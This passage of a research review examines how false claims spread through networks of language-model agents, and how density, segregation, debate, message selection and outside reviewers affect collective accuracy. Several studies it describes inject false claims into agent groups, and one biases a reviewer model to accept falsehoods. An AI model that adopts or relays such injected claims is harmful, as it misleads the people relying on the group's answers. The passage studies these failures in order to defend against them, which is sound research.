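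Jamshidi calculated the reproduction numbers by adding up modelled chances that agents would adopt a claim, not by counting how many agents repeated it. These chances depend on the sender's confidence, the disagreement between the agents and their positions in the network, but not on whether the claim is true. The same formula would therefore predict that a network with a high number also spreads corrections well. Jamshidi also reports two values, 0.34 and 0.04, for agents that were not under attack. The order of the three networks is therefore more informative than how far each number is from 1.

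Dense networks were more accurate in Han and colleagues' experiment and less accurate in Jamshidi's. The most likely reason is that the messages differed in quality. In Han's experiment, GPT-4o working alone judged 70 percent of the Snopes claims correctly, so most of what its neighbours read was right, whereas Jamshidi deliberately added false claims.

### More links or more messages

A dense network can spread errors more because it has more links or because its agents send more messages in total. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, separated these explanations mathematically. Their model follows one false claim. An agent may not have received it, may have received it without repeating it, may be spreading it, or may have rejected it. If every agent has *k* neighbours, then:

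reproduction number = q × τ × k

Here *q* is the chance that an agent exposed to the claim adopts it, and τ is the average exposure each link provides while the sender is spreading the claim. Checking claims before repeating them lowers *q*. Correcting agents sooner after they adopt a claim lowers τ.

In the researchers' example of 32 agents, *q* is one third and τ is 0.12, so the reproduction number is 0.64 with 16 neighbours per agent and 1.20 with 30. But agents also need enough neighbours to pool answers with. If each agent is independently right 65 percent of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right at least 90 percent of the time. Networks with 16 to 24 neighbours per agent meet this requirement and keep the reproduction number below 1. If *q* is two thirds, no network does both, because the reproduction number is already 1.28 with 16 neighbours.

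The vote calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent. If the agents tend to make the same errors, extra links may add little accuracy while still giving the false claim more ways to spread.

The result changes if each sender has a fixed communication budget *b* to divide among its neighbours. Each link then provides an exposure of *b*/*k*, and the number of neighbours cancels out:

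reproduction number = q × (b / k) × k = q × b

Adding links no longer makes a new error more likely to spread. In simulations with a *q* of two thirds and a *b* of 1.8, the reproduction number was 1.2 at every density, though the chance that the claim spread to at least seven agents still varied between 16 and 28 percent. When each link instead provided a fixed exposure, that chance rose from 27 percent with 16 neighbours to 58 percent with 30.

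Niu and colleagues ran an experiment with real models, but it did not test the fixed budget. Six grok-4.3 agents each had a private source with a stated reliability between 74 and 90 percent. They then received a false report with a stated reliability of 80 percent. In all 420 decisions, the agents followed whichever had the higher stated reliability, or said they were unsure when the two were equal. Two of the six private sources were rated below the false report, so in every network a third of the exposed agents adopted it.

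The first agent to spread the claim convinced an average of 0.67 neighbours when it had two, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five. This shows that more agents adopt a claim when more are exposed to it, but it doesn't show how readily agents believe a falsehood when no reliability is stated. In 12 tasks that the researchers followed to the end, the claim convinced 20 percent of the other agents in the ring and 33 percent in both denser networks. An agent in the ring that rejected the claim could keep it from reaching agents further along.

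### Separation and accuracy in the same society

The experiments above varied the number of links but did not measure segregation. The closest test of how separation relates to accuracy is the TraitMix design in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026). Bin Tareaf measured segregation, dispersion and collective accuracy together in 991 simulations, nearly all with 100 agents.

The agents discussed political topics such as gun control and immigration on a simulated social network for 30 rounds. They could post, reply, and follow or unfollow one another. The researcher also asked them privately to give their opinions on a scale from −3 to +3 and to estimate figures published by the World Bank. All agents in a society ran on the same model, usually Llama 3.1 8B, but were assigned different personalities.

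In one set of simulations, the average personality stayed the same while the variation around it changed. The table compares the baseline societies with those whose personalities varied least.

| Measure | Baseline | Homogeneous |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of opinions | 1.26 | 0.49 |
| Replies between opposing camps | 16.5% | about 4% |
| Follow ties within a camp | about 68% | about 84% |

By these measures, opinions in the homogeneous societies were less spread out, but the agents were more segregated. Most agents were on the same side and rarely exchanged replies with the few on the other. Judged by its spread of opinions alone, such a society would have looked moderate, even though disagreement had little chance of being heard.

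The evidence for segregation is stronger for replies than for follow ties. Only 14.5 percent of possible pairs in the homogeneous societies held opposing opinions, so random ties would also have fallen within a camp about 85 percent of the time. Across all the Llama 3.1 simulations, the assortativity coefficient for opinions in the follow network averaged −0.02, and no personality mix changed it much. But only about 4 percent of replies were between camps, well below the 14.5 percent expected from random replies.

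Societies with highly agreeable agents avoided disagreement even more clearly. Replies between camps fell from 72 in the baseline to 25, even though these societies had only 17 percent fewer opposing pairs and exchanged more replies overall (598 against 435).

### Contact and collective accuracy

Bin Tareaf measured collective accuracy by how close the average of all the agents' estimates was to the true value. This creates a problem, because an average can improve simply when the individual estimates are more varied:

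error of the average = average individual error − diversity of estimates

Suppose the true value is 100 and two agents estimate 80 and 140. Their squared errors are 400 and 1,600, which average 1,000. Each estimate is 30 away from their average of 110, so their diversity is 30 squared, or 900. The squared error of the average estimate is the difference, 100. Varied personalities could improve the average in this way while also increasing contact between camps, even if the contact itself had no effect on accuracy.

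Across 258 simulations with Llama 3.1, societies with more replies between camps were more accurate (a correlation of 0.41). After adjusting for individual accuracy, diversity of estimates and variation in personality, the correlation was still 0.24. Three other measures, including the variance of opinions, were no longer significantly linked to accuracy.

The remaining link between more contact and better estimates came from comparing societies with different mixes of personalities. Among societies with the same mix, the average correlation was only 0.11 and not statistically significant. Some mixes may produce both without one causing the other.

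Contact probably did not work by correcting mistakes. The agents barely changed their private estimates during the discussion, even though an average of 38 of the 100 agents engaged with posts announcing the tasks.

A second task tested more directly whether useful information spread. Agents chose between two candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the weaker candidate, but each agent also had two private facts from a set, and the full set showed that the other candidate was better. Only about 12 percent chose correctly after discussion, and societies with more contact between camps did no better. The task was hard and scores were near the bottom of the scale, so it could have missed a small benefit from more contact. Still, TraitMix offers little evidence that messages between camps led agents to correct their answers.

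Personality's effect on accuracy often reversed when Bin Tareaf changed details such as the network or the model. Because no society mixed model families, the results do not show whether contact between families would help agents catch one another's errors.

### Independent answers and selected messages

If agents answer before they talk, their peers cannot persuade them to drop a right answer in the first round. Meng and colleagues and Han and colleagues both had agents answer first, but neither tested what would happen if agents talked from the start. Meng and colleagues did compare discussion with a vote on the agents' independent answers, in a task where agents chose between two answers to competition mathematics problems.

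| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on three independent answers | 46.3% | 57.5% | 59.0% |
| Debate among three agents | 52.8% | 63.5% | 59.8% |
| Vote on six independent answers | 52.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |

Debate beat a vote on three answers but generated about twice as much text. A vote on six answers generated about as much text as debate. It nearly matched debate on one model, did worse than debate on another and better on the third. Much of the apparent benefit of discussion could therefore come from the extra computation.

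However, a vote cannot combine facts held by different agents. For tasks that require this, Meng and colleagues tried to deliver only useful messages. Their method has an agent read every possible combination of messages and measures how each combination changes the agent's internal activations. It then uses past questions with known answers to predict which combination will help most. On questions whose evidence was spread across three agents, this method was 4.4 to 7.2 points more accurate than delivering both of the other agents' messages.

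In one case, two agents answered a question about where the husband of Frances Vane, Marchioness of Londonderry, died. One named the wrong husband, and the other correctly answered London. An agent that read both messages answered "1864", but it answered London when it read only the correct one. In another case, two messages about a beehive each left out a different step and ended in a wrong answer. An agent that read both worked out the right answer, although neither message was enough by itself. Discarding every message with a wrong answer would therefore lose some useful reasoning.

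Training the method requires known answers. The number of combinations also doubles with each additional message, which may make the method impractical for large groups.

### Reviewers with separate evidence

A reviewer from another model family may still repeat a group's mistake if both rely on the same source. Jamshidi tested a reviewer that checked individual claims from outside the conversation. This reviewer lowered the share of false, unsupported claims from 11.8 to 8.9 percent, while disabling unreliable agents lowered it to 10.4 percent. Using both measures and also reducing trust in agents that had made false claims lowered it to 7.2 percent.

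A stricter threshold for disabling agents raised the average number disabled from 1.2 to 1.9 of the six. False claims fell further, to 6.1 percent, but accuracy also fell, from 86.7 to 84.1 percent, probably because the group lost useful answers too.

The outside reviewer was also a weak point. When Jamshidi biased it towards accepting false claims, accuracy was 75 percent, compared with 98 percent or more without an attack. A group that relies heavily on one reviewer also needs a way to check that reviewer.

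### Fewer links or isolated groups

Reducing the number of ties between agents doesn't necessarily split them into isolated groups. Ten agents in a ring, each tied to its two neighbors, have only ten ties, yet any two agents are at most five steps apart. Two isolated groups of five, with every possible tie inside each group, have 20 ties but no path between the groups.

The networks in these experiments (rings, stars and full networks) were all connected. The results support limiting how many messages agents read in some situations, but they do not show that splitting a population into isolated groups would help. Isolation would stop a false claim that started in one group from spreading to others, but it would also prevent other groups from correcting it.

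A compromise would be to prevent agents from dropping some of the links between groups. None of these experiments tested this. The random pairing by Piao and colleagues came closest, and it had little effect once camps had formed. A single permanent link between the two groups of five would put every agent within three steps of every other, so contact would be easy to restore.

Correction might remain rare, though, because the agent at the end of the reserved link would still read four messages from its own group for every one from outside. Meng and colleagues' agents corrected few mistakes in a similar position, even though one message they read contained the right evidence. A useful test would therefore vary both the number of reserved links and how many messages from its own group an agent reads alongside the outsider's, while keeping the total number of messages the same.
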